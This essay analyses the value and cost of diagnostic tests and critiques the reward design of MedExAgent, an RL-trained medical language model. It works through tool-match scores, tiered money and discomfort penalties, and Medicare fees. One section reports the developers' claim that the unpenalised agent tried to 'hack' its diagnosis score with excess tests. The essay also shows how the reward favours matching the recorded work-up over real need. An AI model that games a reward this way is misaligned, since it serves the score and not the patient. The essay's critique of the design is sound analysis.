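Suppose the earlier patient, with a 95% chance of A and both mistakes equally bad, can also have a second test that is 90% accurate and makes its errors independently of the first. Each test is worth nothing alone, because A is still more likely after a single result of B. But if both results are B, the probability of B is 81% and the diagnosis changes. A doctor who diagnoses B only in that case is right 98.1% of the time, compared with 95% without tests, so the pair is worth 0.031.

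The second test is needed only when the first gives B, which happens in 14% of cases. The doctor orders 1.14 tests per patient on average, and the plan is worthwhile if each test costs less than about 0.027. At a price of 0.01, an agent that looks only one step ahead would refuse the first test and never discover that the second was worth ordering. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* calls such a rule myopic, because tests can be useful together even when each is insufficient alone. Reinforcement learning can in principle avoid the problem, because the reward comes at the end of the case and covers the whole sequence. But the agent can learn the plan only if it happens to try the two tests together.

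Böttcher and Felder show that when a doctor treats only if every test is positive, changing the order of the tests leaves the value of information the same but changes the expected cost, since a negative result ends the work-up. It is usually better to start with tests that are cheap, harmless and seldom positive. One of their sequences for colorectal cancer starts with a $19 stool test, continues with a $649 stool DNA test, and ends with a $1,400 colonoscopy. In a population where 2% have the cancer, only about 1.7% of people would reach the colonoscopy. A colonoscopy may be poor value as the first test but well worth the money after two positive results, and a flat charge for it does not reflect this difference.

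Böttcher and Felder assume that the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true condition, but acknowledge that results may be correlated in practice. Correlation can eliminate the gain, since a second test for A and B that always made the same mistakes as the first would add no information.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

The rule requires the pre-test probability and the test's error rates, and doctors often know neither well. Manski notes that researchers usually measure sensitivity and specificity in special groups of patients whose true condition they can establish, then assume the figures hold for everyone else. The accuracy figures for the TSH test, for example, came from patients referred to a specialist clinic.

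Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, argue that even a free test may not be worth doing if its error rates are uncertain. In their example, the doctor knows only that the test for A and B is between 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, and 90% accurate. Before the test, the probability of A is 80%. After a result of A, it is between 80% and 97%, and after a result of B, between 31% and 80%. Either result replaces the single figure with a range that includes it, which statisticians call dilation. A doctor who judges each decision by its worst case is no better off after a result of A and worse off after a result of B, and so would prefer not to do the test.

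This can happen with tests that appear excellent. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an influential study reported that chest CT scans detected 96.5% of infections, as judged by an imperfect laboratory test. Obradović and Ziegler reanalysed the data and could not rule out that the scan was a test of this kind.

The argument depends on the doctor's attitude to uncertainty. A doctor who gives each possible accuracy a weight and takes the average will never be harmed by a free result. If the average is 70%, though, the test for A and B is worth nothing when A has an 80% probability, whereas at 90% accuracy it was worth 0.10. Manski also observes that statisticians who favour this approach have struggled to say where the weights should come from. In a simulated clinic this problem doesn't arise, because the developer sets the probabilities. But an agent trained there may learn a rule that is exactly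 right for the simulator and treats the accuracy of real tests as more certain than it is.

### Putting money, discomfort and missed disease on one scale

The price of a test must be in the same units as its benefit so that one can be subtracted from the other. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a draft textbook chapter, uses dollars to decide when to test for influenza. An antiviral drug costs $60 and shortens the illness by about a day, which the chapter values at $160, so treating a patient who has flu has a net benefit of $100. For a test with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity, testing makes sense when the probability of flu is between 4% and 70% if the test is free, or between 17% and 57% if it costs $10.

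The $160 value for a day without flu is the weak point, because the writers simply chose it. If the day is worth $320, the $10 test is worthwhile only when the chance of flu is between 7% and 39%. Changing this value alone changes the recommendation for a patient with a 50% chance of flu, from having the test at $160 to taking the drug without a test at $320.

Health economists often put a monetary value on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. Böttcher and Felder use $100,000 in their colorectal example. A colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 0.04% of patients, and 7.5% of those perforations are fatal. These deaths shorten life by an average of four or five hours per patient examined, a loss worth around $50, compared with a fee of $1,400. The calculation leaves out discomfort, which is what most patients would notice.

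Many people will object that pain, money and a missed cancer have no common measure. According to the UCSF chapter, reducing such things to dollars is usually difficult, and its formulas are meant to help students understand the theory, not for use with patients. The usual reply is that every decision about a test implies an exchange rate between harms and benefits, whether or not anyone writes it down. Böttcher and Felder cite a urologist who would do at most ten ultrasound examinations, each with a probe in the rectum, to find one cancer, even if the ultrasound were perfect. The urologist had in effect set the value of finding a cancer equal to the burden of ten examinations, without using dollars. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* likewise starts by observing that clinicians usually weigh harm and benefit intuitively when they are unsure of a diagnosis.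 The reply is persuasive, but it shows only that each decision involves some exchange rate, and people may reasonably differ on what that rate should be.

They differ partly because they are making different decisions. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) separates advice on how an individual should choose from cost-benefit analysis, which concerns a group. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) take the group's perspective in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, calculating that, at $150,000 per life-year, emergency departments should cut 49% of their tests for heart attack. A patient with chest pain and good insurance has little reason to value a year of her own life at $150,000. Böttcher and Felder let the trade-off between the benefit and harm of treatment vary from patient to patient, and cite other researchers who want doctors to establish it by talking with the patient. An agent trained with a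 single cost weight applies the same trade-off to everyone.

Another objection is that the method gives answers doctors reject. de Rooij and colleagues report that, by calculation, doctors should start treating tuberculosis when its probability reaches about 2% to 3%, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors regret a death from an unneeded treatment more than a death from an untreated disease, and expected utility does not account well for such feelings. In a study from Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the doctors' own threshold was 52.5%. In a study from South Asia, including them did not raise the calculated threshold. Regret therefore seems to explain only part of the gap. Doctors may also make mistakes when combining the risks in their heads, since their estimates of the separate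 risks were close to those in the literature and the difference appeared only when they combined them.

People can disagree about the exchange rate and still make the same decision, because the decision changes only when the rate crosses a threshold. For the patient with a 5% chance of B, if the test is priced at 0.10 and missing A still costs 1, the test is worth its price when missing B costs between about 4.3 and about 150. Someone who thinks missing B is five times as bad as missing A and someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should both order the test. Someone who weights the two mistakes equally, as in a plain accuracy score, would skip the test and diagnose A, and someone who thinks missing B is two hundred times as bad would skip it and treat for B.

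## A reward that charges for unnecessary tests, step by step

MedExAgent, the agent that Gao and colleagues introduced with the case of the tired patient, learns from an explicit exchange rate between tests and diagnoses. In training, a correct diagnosis earns it 1 point, and each unneeded test costs it between 0.03 and 0.1, plus a little more for departing from the tests in the source case. The agent is a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, built on an open medical model called Meditron3-8B. Its reward for a case has three parts:

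Reward = diagnosis score + 0.5 × tool-match score − 0.1 × cost penalty

The agent trained with this penalty ordered far fewer tests than one trained without it and was also more accurate, though the gain in accuracy probably came from learning to stop. The penalty applies to any test missing from the source case, even one that most doctors would consider reasonable.

### The three parts of the reward

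A second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scores the agent's diagnosis by comparing it with the one in the source case. It splits each diagnosis into separate conditions, then divides the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If a patient has a broken arm and a mild infection, an agent that names only the fracture scores 1/2. Gao and colleagues checked this judge on 99 pairs of diagnoses, and it accepted 30 of 33 synonyms and rejected 31 of 33 wrong answers. When the judge rejects a synonym, the agent loses a full point, as much as it would lose for ten unneeded tests of the highest cost. But this error should be about equally likely whatever tests the agent ordered, so it makes training noisier without favouring more or fewer tests.

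The tool-match score measures how closely the agent's tests match the reference work-up, which is the list of tests recorded in the source case. It is an adaptation of the reward in *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), a method for training language models to call software tools. In MedExAgent every test is a tool, which the agent calls by name along with any settings (a scan might need a body part). The formula is:

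Tool-match score = [J + Σ (P + V)] / [1 + Σ (1 + k)]

The sums run over the recorded tests. J is the overlap between the names of the ordered tests and the recorded tests. For each recorded test that the agent ordered, P is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the names of the settings, V is the number of settings with the right value, and k is the number of settings the recorded test has. A perfect match scores 1.

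Qian and colleagues calculate J from sets of tool names, so calling the same tool twice doesn't change it. Gao and colleagues replaced this with an overlap that counts repeats. For each test, they compare the number of times the agent ordered it with the number of times the record contains it. They add up the smaller numbers across all tests and divide by the sum of the larger ones. If the record contains one TSH and the agent orders two, J is 1/2; the original version would give 1.

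The cost penalty uses a money tier and a discomfort tier for each test, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The developers based these on US Medicare fees and on how invasive a procedure is. They add up both tiers for all unnecessary tests and divide the total by 6, the most that a single test can score. They never define "unnecessary", but the reference work-up is the simulator's only standard of need, so the word presumably means any test outside it. An unnecessary blood test in the lowest money tier scores (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.5, because drawing blood is in the second discomfort tier. Multiplied by the cost weight of 0.1, this lowers the agent's reward by 0.05. The total has no upper limit, so ten unnecessary tests in the top tier for both money and discomfort would cancel out a correct diagnosis. Questions to the patient carry no penalty.

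### One case scored by hand

Suppose the tired patient's source case records three tests, a TSH, a free T4 and a complete blood count, each with one setting. The agent asks about her sleep and her weight, then orders a TSH, a free T4, a brain MRI and a second TSH. It correctly diagnoses hypothyroidism. Its reward is as follows:

- The *diagnosis score* is 1.
- The *tool-match score* starts with the overlap of names. One TSH and one free T4 match, out of a total of five (two TSH, one free T4, one blood count and one MRI), so J = 2/5 = 0.4. The two matching tests each add 1 for P and 1 for V. The score is (0.4 + 4) / (1 + 3 × 2) = 0.629, and half of that is 0.314.
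- The *cost penalty* applies to the MRI, the only test outside the record. If its money tier is 3 and its discomfort tier 1, it scores 4/6 = 0.667, and a tenth of that is 0.067.

The total is 1 + 0.314 − 0.067 = 1.248. The table compares this with other ways the case could have gone.

| Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Diagnosis score | Tool match × 0.5 | Cost × 0.1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
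| TSH, free T4, blood count | Right | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.500 |
| The same, plus a brain MRI | Right | 1 | 0.482 | 0.067 | 1.415 |
| TSH twice, free T4, brain MRI | Right | 1 | 0.314 | 0.067 | 1.248 |
| None | Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| TSH, free T4, blood count | Wrong | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

Adding the MRI to an otherwise perfect work-up lowers the reward by 0.085, with 0.067 from the penalty and 0.018 from the worse tool match. An unneeded test in the highest tier for both money and discomfort would lower it by 0.118. The loss from the worse match depends on how many tests are recorded in the source case. If there were only one, that loss would be 0.083, and the highest-tier test would lower the reward by 0.183 in total.

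Each of the three tests on the recorded list that the agent skips lowers the reward by a third of 0.5, or 0.167, twice the penalty for the needless MRI. This applies even to the blood count, which doesn't help diagnose thyroid failure. The reward therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to order tests than to avoid them, and the two incentives act on different tests only if the agent can tell which tests are on the list.

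The effect of a small difference in reward also depends on the other attempts at the same case. Suppose all sixteen attempts reach the right diagnosis, but half of them add the MRI. The rewards are 1.500 and 1.415, and the advantages are +0.042 and −0.042. If the training method divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as the usual version does, they become +1 and −1, exactly as if half the attempts had been right and half wrong. With this division, almost any cost weight above zero pushes the agent firmly towards cheaper work-ups in easy cases. The size of the weight matters mainly in harder cases, where some attempts fail and the reward has to balance accuracy against cost.

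### Training on simulated patients

Gao and colleagues used 5,000 cases for supervised learning, 20,000 for reinforcement learning and 2,000 for evaluation. They took half of the cases from *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), which contains about 1.3 million synthetic patients with a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. The other half came from PMC-Patients, which Zhao, Jin and colleagues extracted from published case reports (*A large-scale dataset of patient summaries for retrieval-based clinical decision support systems*, 2023). Doctors usually write case reports about rare or puzzling patients.

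In the supervised stage, MedExAgent learned to imitate written consultations between two language models. One played the doctor and had the correct diagnosis in its instructions, while the other played the patient. The conversations followed the Calgary–Cambridge guide, a standard scheme for teaching medical interviews.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent had to find the diagnosis by itself. A language model again played the patient, in one of 36 personas. To make the consultations less tidy, the developers had some patients misreport a symptom's location, severity or timing, and altered about a tenth of the test results. These errors seem to have helped, as the agent got 31.4% of diagnoses right on the PMC-Patients cases, compared with 25.4% for a version trained without them.

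The agent chose its tests from a menu of the recorded tests and some randomly selected others, known as distractors. Recorded tests returned the finding from the source case, distractors returned "No significant findings", and anything not on the menu was unavailable. Because the right test was always on the menu, the agent never had to think of it unaided, as a doctor must. Random distractors are probably also easy to reject, since many would have nothing to do with the patient's complaint.

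Gao and colleagues' third evaluation set was 201 patients from *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated consultations. These patients come from US medical licensing questions, and none appeared in training. MedExAgent was right in 37.8% of cases. Aloe-Beta-70B, the best of the larger open models and about nine times MedExAgent's size, was right in 39.5%, a statistical tie.

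### What changed when a part was missing

Gao and colleagues trained one version without the cost penalty and another without the tool-match score to see what each part of the reward contributed. In the table, a diagnosis is correct if it includes every condition in the source case.

| | Full reward | No cost penalty | No tool-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests per case** | | | |
| DDXPlus | 3.75 | 5.65 | 2.38 |
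| PMC-Patients | 4.03 | 9.51 | 1.99 |
| AgentClinic | 3.05 | 7.68 | 1.59 |
| **Correct diagnoses** | | | |
| DDXPlus | 93.9% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| PMC-Patients | 31.4% | 9.4% | 20.3% |
| AgentClinic | 37.8% | 26.4% | 26.9% |
| **Cost-weighted F1** | | | |
| DDXPlus | 0.810 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| PMC-Patients | 0.705 | 0.659 | 0.581 |
| AgentClinic | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.461 |

The cost-weighted F1 score measures agreement with the reference work-up, giving expensive tests more weight. Precision is the share of the agent's spending that went on recorded tests, and recall is the share of the recorded tests, by cost, that the agent ordered. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. In the case scored by hand, with the tier sums as costs, the agent spent 9 of its 13 points on recorded tests (69%) and ordered recorded tests worth 6 of the list's 9 points (67%), for an F1 of 0.68.

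Without the penalty, the agent ordered more than twice as many tests on the two harder sets. Without the tool-match score, it ordered about half as many as the full version. Gao and colleagues attribute the second result to the unopposed cost penalty. The penalty applies only to unrecorded tests, but it can also discourage recorded ones because the agent doesn't know which tests are recorded. If it thinks a test has a 60% chance of being recorded, ordering it carries a 40% chance of a penalty. Without the tool-match score, the agent gains nothing from ordering the test unless it improves the diagnosis.

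The tool-match score reverses this incentive, sometimes too strongly. Suppose the agent has already ordered two of three recorded tests and is considering one more blood test in the lowest money tier. If the test is recorded, the agent's score rises by 0.167, and if not, it falls by 0.062. Ordering the test therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 27% chance of being recorded, or more than 40% for a test in the highest cost tiers. This is true even if the result could not change the diagnosis, in which case the decision-theory rule gives the test no value of information and it is not worth any price.

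The penalty may also have removed some tests that were in the record. On PMC-Patients, the unpenalised agent scored 0.648 on a version of F1 that ignores cost. Even with perfect recall, that score requires a precision of at least 0.48, so about 4.6 of the agent's 9.5 tests per case should have matched the record. The full agent ordered only 4.03 tests per case in total. On AgentClinic, the same arithmetic gives about 4.1 matching tests for the unpenalised agent, while the full agent ordered 3.05 tests in total. These figures are rough because they treat averages as if they described a single case, and some of the matches may be repeats of the same test.

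Gao and colleagues report test counts and F1 scores only for their own versions of the agent. They call its testing cost-efficient, but their results do not show whether it orders fewer or cheaper tests than the larger models whose accuracy it matches.

### Why more tests went with worse diagnoses

Gao and colleagues explain the extra tests as the agent's attempt to "hack" the diagnosis score by gathering as much information as possible. This accounts for the number of tests but not for the wrong answers. If gathering information raised the score, accuracy should have gone up, and if it didn't, the training gave the agent little reason to continue. Yet accuracy on PMC-Patients fell by more than two thirds. On all three sets, the unpenalised agent did worse than a version trained on the same 25,000 cases by supervised learning alone, so reinforcement learning had apparently made it worse at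 diagnosis, the task it was rewarded for.

The unpenalised agent probably often gave no diagnosis at all, perhaps because it was still ordering tests when the consultation reached its limit. This would explain its low score on another published measure, in which a separate model compares the wording of the agent's diagnosis with the correct one and gives a similarity of up to 1. Even wrong diagnoses usually score about 0.5, because they are still medical terms for related complaints. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, was right in only 12.0% of the PMC-Patients cases but had an average similarity of 0.532. The unpenalised agent was right in 9.4% and had an average similarity of 0.160, which wrong diagnoses alone could hardly produce.

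A rough calculation supports this, assuming that a missing diagnosis scores zero and that the unpenalised agent's diagnoses, when it gave them, were as similar to the truth as the full agent's. The unpenalised agent would then have answered in 26% of the PMC-Patients cases, 57% of the AgentClinic cases and 89% of the DDXPlus cases. Its accuracy in the cases it answered would be about 37%, 46% and 94%, compared with the full agent's 31%, 38% and 94%. Those cases may have been easier, so this does not prove that the extra tests helped. But it suggests that the agent's main problem was failing to stop, and that the extra results did not mislead it much.

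There are other possible explanations. The agent may have lost track of which tests it had ordered and their results, as *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found language models do as a work-up gets longer. Distractors may have misled it by returning normal results that a real test would not have given. The training run may also have gone badly, which the published confidence intervals cannot rule out because they cover the choice of evaluation cases but not variation between training runs. Counting the cases that ended without a diagnosis would help to decide between these explanations.

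If extra tests confuse the agent, a cost penalty improves its judgement by keeping useless information away from it. If the agent merely failed to finish, a limit on the number of tests or a small penalty for every turn might have restored its accuracy just as well, without grading tests by cost or discomfort.

The version without the tool-match score ordered half as many tests as the full agent on AgentClinic and got 26.9% of the diagnoses right, compared with 37.8% for the full agent. It may have done worse partly because it skipped tests it needed and partly because it chose worse ones, since the agent also learns from the tool-match score which tests doctors order for which complaints.

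### The source case as the standard of need

The reward treats a test as needed if the source case records it. Qian and colleagues trained models to call software tools. Matching a list of correct calls was a sensible aim for them because their training data included the correct calls at each step. Medicine seldom has a single correct list of tests. One doctor might look for a lung clot with a CT scan and another with a scan of air and blood flow, and both could be right. If the source case records only the air and blood flow scan, an agent that orders the CT scan loses points.

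Recorded tests can be unnecessary. Hsu and colleagues, who also built a simulator from published case reports, warn that the documented tests are not a minimal work-up, since some are redundant and others served to plan the treatment rather than find the disease. MedExAgent is not penalised for ordering such a test and even receives tool-match credit. The agent that Hsu and colleagues trained receives no reward for an undocumented test, but no direct penalty either.

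Their results also show that agreement with the record can be a poor measure of a work-up's quality. On 300 cases of rare disease, GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy of the models compared, at 82%, but the lowest precision, with only 42% of its tests appearing in the source case. A penalty on unrecorded tests would have applied to more than half of the tests it ordered. Some of those tests may well have been wasteful, but the record isn't enough to tell which ones.

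A doctor's assessment of the tests did not closely match the record either. Hsu and colleagues asked an experienced clinician to assess the work-ups in 100 of these cases without knowing which model had produced them. The clinician considered 66.5% of the tests ordered by the researchers' first trained model appropriate, compared with 48.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Yet across all 300 cases, o3-mini's tests matched the record slightly more often (54% against 51%). The comparison rests on one clinician and a subset of the cases, but it indicates that a model can match the record better and still choose worse tests.

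The record is also written with hindsight. A doctor who sensibly orders an early test that comes back normal may leave it out of the write-up because it did not lead to the diagnosis. The reward would then penalise an agent for ordering the same test for the same good reason, even though Verkerk and colleagues would not count the test as low-value care.

A more basic problem is that half of the training cases come from DDXPlus, which has no test results. It describes each patient with up to 110 symptoms and 113 items of medical history, such as risk factors and earlier illnesses. Fansi Tchango and colleagues designed it for the patient interview and expected doctors to order tests afterwards. The reference work-ups for those patients must therefore have come from somewhere else, and Gao and colleagues do not explain where. If a language model wrote them, the agent's standard of necessary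 care partly reflects another model's judgement, and models tend to recommend too much care.

Other papers score tests less strictly. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for ordering brain and nerve scans, counts a reasonable scan that is missing from the source case as unmatched rather than inappropriate. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) sorts tests into required, acceptable and unexpected, because several routes to a diagnosis can be defensible. A cost penalty on unexpected tests alone would not apply to the CT scan for the lung clot. The drawback is that clinicians have to prepare and agree on the lists for each case, and MedExAgent's reinforcement learning used 20,000 cases.

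This scale is also the best argument for using the source cases. An odd omission in one record matters little if the records of hundreds of similar patients include the test, because the agent learns what doctors usually order. But averaging removes only random errors, so if case reports as a group contain heavy testing, or leave out routine tests that came back normal, the agent will learn those patterns too.

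### Tests that never cause a false alarm

In a real clinic, the worst result of an unneeded test is often an abnormal finding with no clinical significance, which can lead to a cascade of further tests. MedExAgent's simulator leaves out this harm because a distractor test always returns "No significant findings". The agent only loses a few hundredths of a point for ordering one.

The errors that the developers added to test results do little to fill this gap. They move a finding to a neighbouring part of the body, drop part of a report, or make its wording uncertain. None of them turns a normal result into an abnormal one. Moving a finding comes closest to a false alarm, since it can change an inflamed stomach to an inflamed liver, but it requires a real abnormality. The agent therefore has little chance to learn that an unexpected abnormal result in a low-risk patient is probably false,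 and the tiers for money and discomfort have to represent all the harm that unneeded tests do.

Automatic normal results can also be wrong. If the agent orders a CT scan for the patient with the lung clot and the scan is a distractor, the result comes back normal, although a real scan would probably have shown the clot. The agent is penalised for the test and also receives false evidence against the right diagnosis. After enough cases like this, it may learn to avoid every test that it does not expect to find in the record.

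*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in simulated consultations based on 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At first the simulator returned "Not Available" for tests missing from the original article. The researchers found that this revealed which requests were outside the expected diagnostic path and discouraged valid alternatives. They changed the simulator so that a language model invents a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the simulator's responses, both real and invented, and flagged only eight as possibly problematic. The same approach would give the CT scan a truthful result in MedExAgent's simulator, and could also produce false alarms if the developers set a rate for them.

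The simulated patients are also sicker than real ones, or at least have less typical illnesses. When Fansi Tchango and colleagues generated the DDXPlus patients, they raised the rate of the rarest diseases to a minimum of 10%, because those diseases would otherwise hardly have appeared. Gao and colleagues chose DDXPlus partly because they considered its mix of diseases realistic. The other half of the training cases come from reports that over-represent unusual illnesses. Every simulated patient has a disease to find, whereas doctors saw no need for any test in two thirds of the visits that Aran's team studied. Because the value of a test depends on the pre-test probability, an agent trained on these patients may learn to test for rare diseases too readily for a family doctor's office, despite the cost penalty.

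### The choice of weights

Gao and colleagues tried four pairs of weights. Three had a cost weight of 0.1, with a tool-match weight of 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1, and the fourth had a cost weight of 0.3 and a tool-match weight of 0.5. They ran reinforcement learning for ten steps with each pair and kept the pair that gave the highest diagnosis score. With a batch size of 64, ten steps cover at most 640 of the 20,000 cases, while the full training took five and a half days. A tendency to order nine tests per case, or fewer than two, may take much longer than ten steps to develop.

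The diagnosis score was the only criterion, so the number of tests, their cost and the patients' discomfort played no part in the choice. This is a reasonable way to find a penalty that does not interfere with learning, but it does not establish how much expense and pain a correct diagnosis is worth. At a weight of 0.1, leaving aside the tool-match score, one correct diagnosis is worth ten unneeded tests of the highest cost. By coincidence, this matches the urologist's limit of ten ultrasound examinations per cancer found. The urologist was weighing discomfort against benefit, while MedExAgent uses 0.1 because it gave the best diagnosis score after ten steps.

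The agent was fully trained at only two cost weights, 0 and 0.1. It was more accurate at 0.1, but two points are too few to tell whether 0.05 would have kept more of the useful tests, or at what weight accuracy would begin to fall.

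## Grading money and discomfort into tiers

Gao and colleagues grade each test on two three-step scales, one for money and one for discomfort, and add the two grades. MedExAgent's cost weight multiplies the resulting score, so changing the weight cannot correct any distortion in the grades. The scales put most tests in a sensible order but understate the differences between them. With plausible cut-offs, the agent's penalty for an unneeded liver biopsy is only twice that for an unneeded blood count, although Medicare pays 37 times as much for the biopsy.

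### Money tiers from Medicare's price lists

Gao and colleagues took the money tiers for scans and procedures from the 2026 Medicare physician fee schedule, and those for laboratory tests from the Medicare laboratory fee schedule for the last quarter of 2025.

The physician schedule assigns each service relative value units (RVUs), which measure the resources needed to provide it compared with other services. Most of the units cover the doctor's work and the practice's expenses, such as staff and equipment, and a few cover malpractice insurance. Medicare multiplies the total by a conversion factor, a dollar amount it sets every year (Hall Render, *Key Highlights from the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*, 2025). The 2026 factor is $33.40 for most doctors and slightly higher for those in certain alternative payment schemes (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Releases 2026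 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*, 2025). A two-view chest X-ray has 0.99 units, so its national rate is $33.07. A brain MRI without contrast dye has 5.85 units, so its rate is $195.40. Medicare then adjusts the payment for local costs (MedLearn Publishing's coding guide).

Laboratory tests have no RVUs because Medicare sets their fees directly in dollars. It paid $7.77 for an automated blood count in 2022. The trade publication Dark Daily reports that the laboratory fee schedule has been largely frozen since 2020, so the rate has probably not changed.

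The MedExAgent paper doesn't give the cut-offs between the money tiers or a list of graded tests. It also doesn't explain how Gao and colleagues combined a list in RVUs with one in dollars. If they graded laboratory tests only against each other, a blood test in the high tier could be cheaper than a scan in the low one.

### Discomfort tiers from a scale of invasiveness

For discomfort, Gao and colleagues grade an exam by how far it penetrates the body:

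- *Tier 1* is for non-invasive exams, such as an X-ray or an external physical examination.
- *Tier 2* is for superficial penetration, such as a blood draw, a swab or a standard endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube into the gut.
- *Tier 3* is for invasive procedures, such as a biopsy, a catheterisation or surgical exploration.

A laboratory test takes the tier of the method that collects the sample, so every blood test is in tier 2.

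*The access and invasiveness-based classification of medical procedures* (Whiteley, Davey and Placzek, 2024), which Gao and colleagues cite as their source, proposed a finer, two-part scale. A letter describes access to the body: A for none, B for a natural opening such as the mouth, and C for going through the skin or another surface layer. A number describes invasiveness, from 1 for none to 6 for full surgical incisions, with surface damage, needles and wider tubes in between.

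Whiteley and colleagues wanted to clarify terminology. They found that medical papers and patient websites described the same procedures, such as Botox injections and ultrasound with a vaginal probe, as both "non-invasive" and "minimally invasive", which could give patients unrealistic expectations. Their scale describes what a procedure does to the body and doesn't measure the pain or distress it causes.

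Even as a measure of invasiveness, Whiteley and colleagues' scale is only one of several, and they differ on blood draws and endoscopies, the two exams in MedExAgent's second tier. On this scale, a blood draw should be about C3 because a needle goes through the skin. An endoscopy is B1 or B2 because it goes through the mouth and usually does little or no damage, so it ranks as less invasive. *What is an invasive procedure?* proposes a definition, developed from 3,946 research papers, that includes instruments passed through a natural opening but excludes punctures made only with a needle. Under that definition, an endoscopy is invasive and a blood draw isn't. Putting the two exams in the same tier is a compromise between these views, though patients probably wouldn't see them as equivalent.

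*What does it mean to call a medical device invasive?* concludes that the word has no agreed meaning in medicine. De Marco, Simons and colleagues, in *What makes a medical intervention invasive?*, argue that the usual definition, that something is invasive if it breaks the skin or enters the body, misses much of how people use the word. For example, invasiveness comes in degrees and can depend on the alternatives. A fixed tier for each exam can reflect the degree of invasiveness but not its dependence on the alternatives.

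### Five exams on both scales

The table grades five common exams. The actual money cut-offs are unpublished, so the table uses assumed ones, with the low tier going up to $50 and the high tier starting above $150. The penalties apply to unneeded exams at the cost weight of 0.1 and exclude the tool-match score.

| Exam | Medicare fee | Money tier | Discomfort tier | Penalty | Fee ÷ blood count's | Penalty ÷ blood count's |
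|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood count | $7.77 | 1 | 2 | 0.050 | 1 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray, two views | $33.07 | 1 | 1 | 0.033 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| Brain MRI, no contrast | $195.40 | 3 | 1 | 0.067 | 25 | 1.33 |
| Upper endoscopy, in an office | $323.85 | 3 | 2 | 0.083 | 42 | 1.67 |
| Liver biopsy, by needle | $287.92 | 3 | 3 | 0.100 | 37 | 2 |

The X-ray and MRI fees come from the *CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables 7xxxx series*, and the biopsy fee comes from the *CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables non-7xxxx series*. The endoscopy fee is Medicare's proposed 2026 rate, from *2026 MPFS Proposed Rule Payments*.

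The highest fee is 42 times the lowest, but the highest penalty is only three times the lowest. The agent loses 0.2 for four unneeded blood counts and the same for three unneeded MRI scans, though Medicare would pay about $31 for the blood counts and $586 for the scans. If the high tier started at $250 instead of $150, an MRI would drop to the medium tier and carry the same penalty as a blood count.

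The lowest possible penalty is also well above zero. The agent loses 0.033 for an exam in tier 1 on both scales if the source case does not record it. An external physical examination, such as feeling the patient's neck for a swollen thyroid, is in the lowest discomfort tier. If it is also in the lowest money tier, it carries the same penalty as a chest X-ray, whereas a question carries none. This is an odd incentive, because examining the patient properly is one of the cheapest ways to avoid unnecessary tests.

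### One needle, several penalties

Another problem is that the penalty counts the needle separately for each blood test, even though a nurse can usually fill all the tubes from one puncture. Suppose the agent orders five unneeded blood tests for the tired patient, all in the lowest money tier. Each adds 0.050 to the penalty, for a total of 0.25. If the needle were counted only once, the total would be 0.117.

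The penalty is even more excessive when some of the tests are needed. If the agent orders a TSH that is in the source case and a lipid panel that is not, the patient needs a blood draw anyway, so two thirds of the penalty for the lipid panel is for discomfort she would have felt without it.

This could teach the agent to order a few expensive tests instead of several cheap ones, which would usually be a mistake. But the tests that AI systems added most often in Aran's study were routine blood panels, and a cheap panel can lead to a long cascade. Penalising blood tests more than their fee and discomfort justify might partly make up for harm that the tiers leave out. Any such benefit would be accidental, because the extra penalty depends on how many tests share a blood draw, not on how likely each one is to cause a false alarm.

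### Adding up ranks

The tiers are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distances between steps. Discomfort tier 3 is worse than tier 2, but the definitions don't make that gap equal to the gap between tiers 1 and 2. Adding tier numbers treats all the gaps as equal.

Any other increasing numbers would represent the tiers just as well. If the developers had numbered the discomfort tiers 1, 4 and 9, the blood count would score 1 + 4 = 5 and the MRI 3 + 1 = 4, so the blood count would become more heavily penalised than the MRI. The order of the two tests in the table above depends on a choice of numbers that has no medical basis.

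Adding the scales together also sets an exchange rate between money and discomfort, because one step on either carries the same 0.017 penalty. With the assumed cut-offs, a chest CT without contrast, at $132.60, is in the medium money tier and the brain MRI is in the high one. The $63 price difference therefore counts as much as the difference in discomfort between a blood draw and a liver biopsy, though most people would probably pay much more than $63 to have the blood draw instead. The exchange rate also varies, since two tests priced at $149 and $151 differ by a full step too.

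A developer could give money and discomfort separate weights, which would make the exchange rate between them explicit. A clinician or patient group could then object to that rate, though the steps between tiers would still be uneven.

### Why coarse grades may still be reasonable

Medical prices vary so much that a precise figure can be misleading. *GraphDx* (2026), a paper on another system for step-by-step diagnosis, has a language model estimate typical US prices, and its instructions to the model include an example price of $50 for a blood count. That is more than six times the Medicare rate, but both prices fall in the low tier under the cut-offs used here.

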